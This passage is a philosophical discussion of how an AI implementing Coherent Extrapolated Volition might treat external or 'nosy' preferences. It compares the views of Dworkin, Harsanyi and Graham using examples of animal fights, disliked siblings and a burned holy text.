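For the animal fights, the result depends on whether animals count as "others". If they do, the fallback would leave out the part of each organizer that doesn't care what happens to the animals. If only people count, the organizers could pass the test by being considerate to one another, while a passionate objector might fail it. If she would end the fights at once given the power, without asking what the organizers wanted or caring what became of them, the AI would leave out the part of her that was most determined to protect the animals.

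### Leaving out nosy preferences altogether

An older proposal is to keep such preferences out of the sum from the start. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He thought counting external preferences gave some people more than their share of influence. Suppose people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers. Each swimmer then benefits from their preferences as well as his own. Similarly, if people vote against the siblings out of contempt, the siblings count for less than everyone else.

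This would protect the siblings and the people who burn the text, and it would take away the fanatics' power over others. But kindness to others is also an external preference. The objector to the animal fights wants nothing for herself, so the AI would ignore her, as it would have ignored the people in Britain who petitioned against the slave trade. Enslaved people could have objected for themselves if the AI had counted them, but CEV would count neither the animals nor anyone who objected on their behalf.

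The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that good will towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. On his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, except for the malicious part of him. His rule would keep the objector's pity for the animals and remove the fanatics' wish to hurt heretics. It gives the siblings less protection, because someone can be disgusted by them without malice. The believer's reverence isn't malicious either, so her wish to stop the burning would still count.

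Graham objects to excluding nosy preferences. He argues that the moral significance of an action includes what had to happen to make it possible, as well as what it causes, and he extends this point to preferences. A man who wants a cheap shirt may seem to want something only for himself, but he can't have it unless other people grow the cotton and work in the factory for low wages. If a preference is nosy because satisfying it would affect how other people live, his preference is also nosy to some degree.

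The man doesn't care how the workers live as long as he gets his shirt, while a woman who objects to the siblings cares only about how they live. That difference is enough to define a nosy preference, but it isn't obviously a reason to count his preference and ignore hers, since the workers may suffer more from his indifference than the siblings would from her disapproval.

Graham's point is strongest for the animal fights. A spectator's wish to watch looks personal because he only wants entertainment, but he can't have it unless animals bleed. Under Dworkin's distinction, the AI would count his wish and ignore the objector's. To avoid this, the designers would have to tell the AI that the animals are victims and that their suffering matters more than the spectator's fun. Many designers might be happy to do so, but others might be just as happy to tell it that the holy text is a victim. Yudkowsky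 proposed CEV so that neither group would have to be trusted with the decision.
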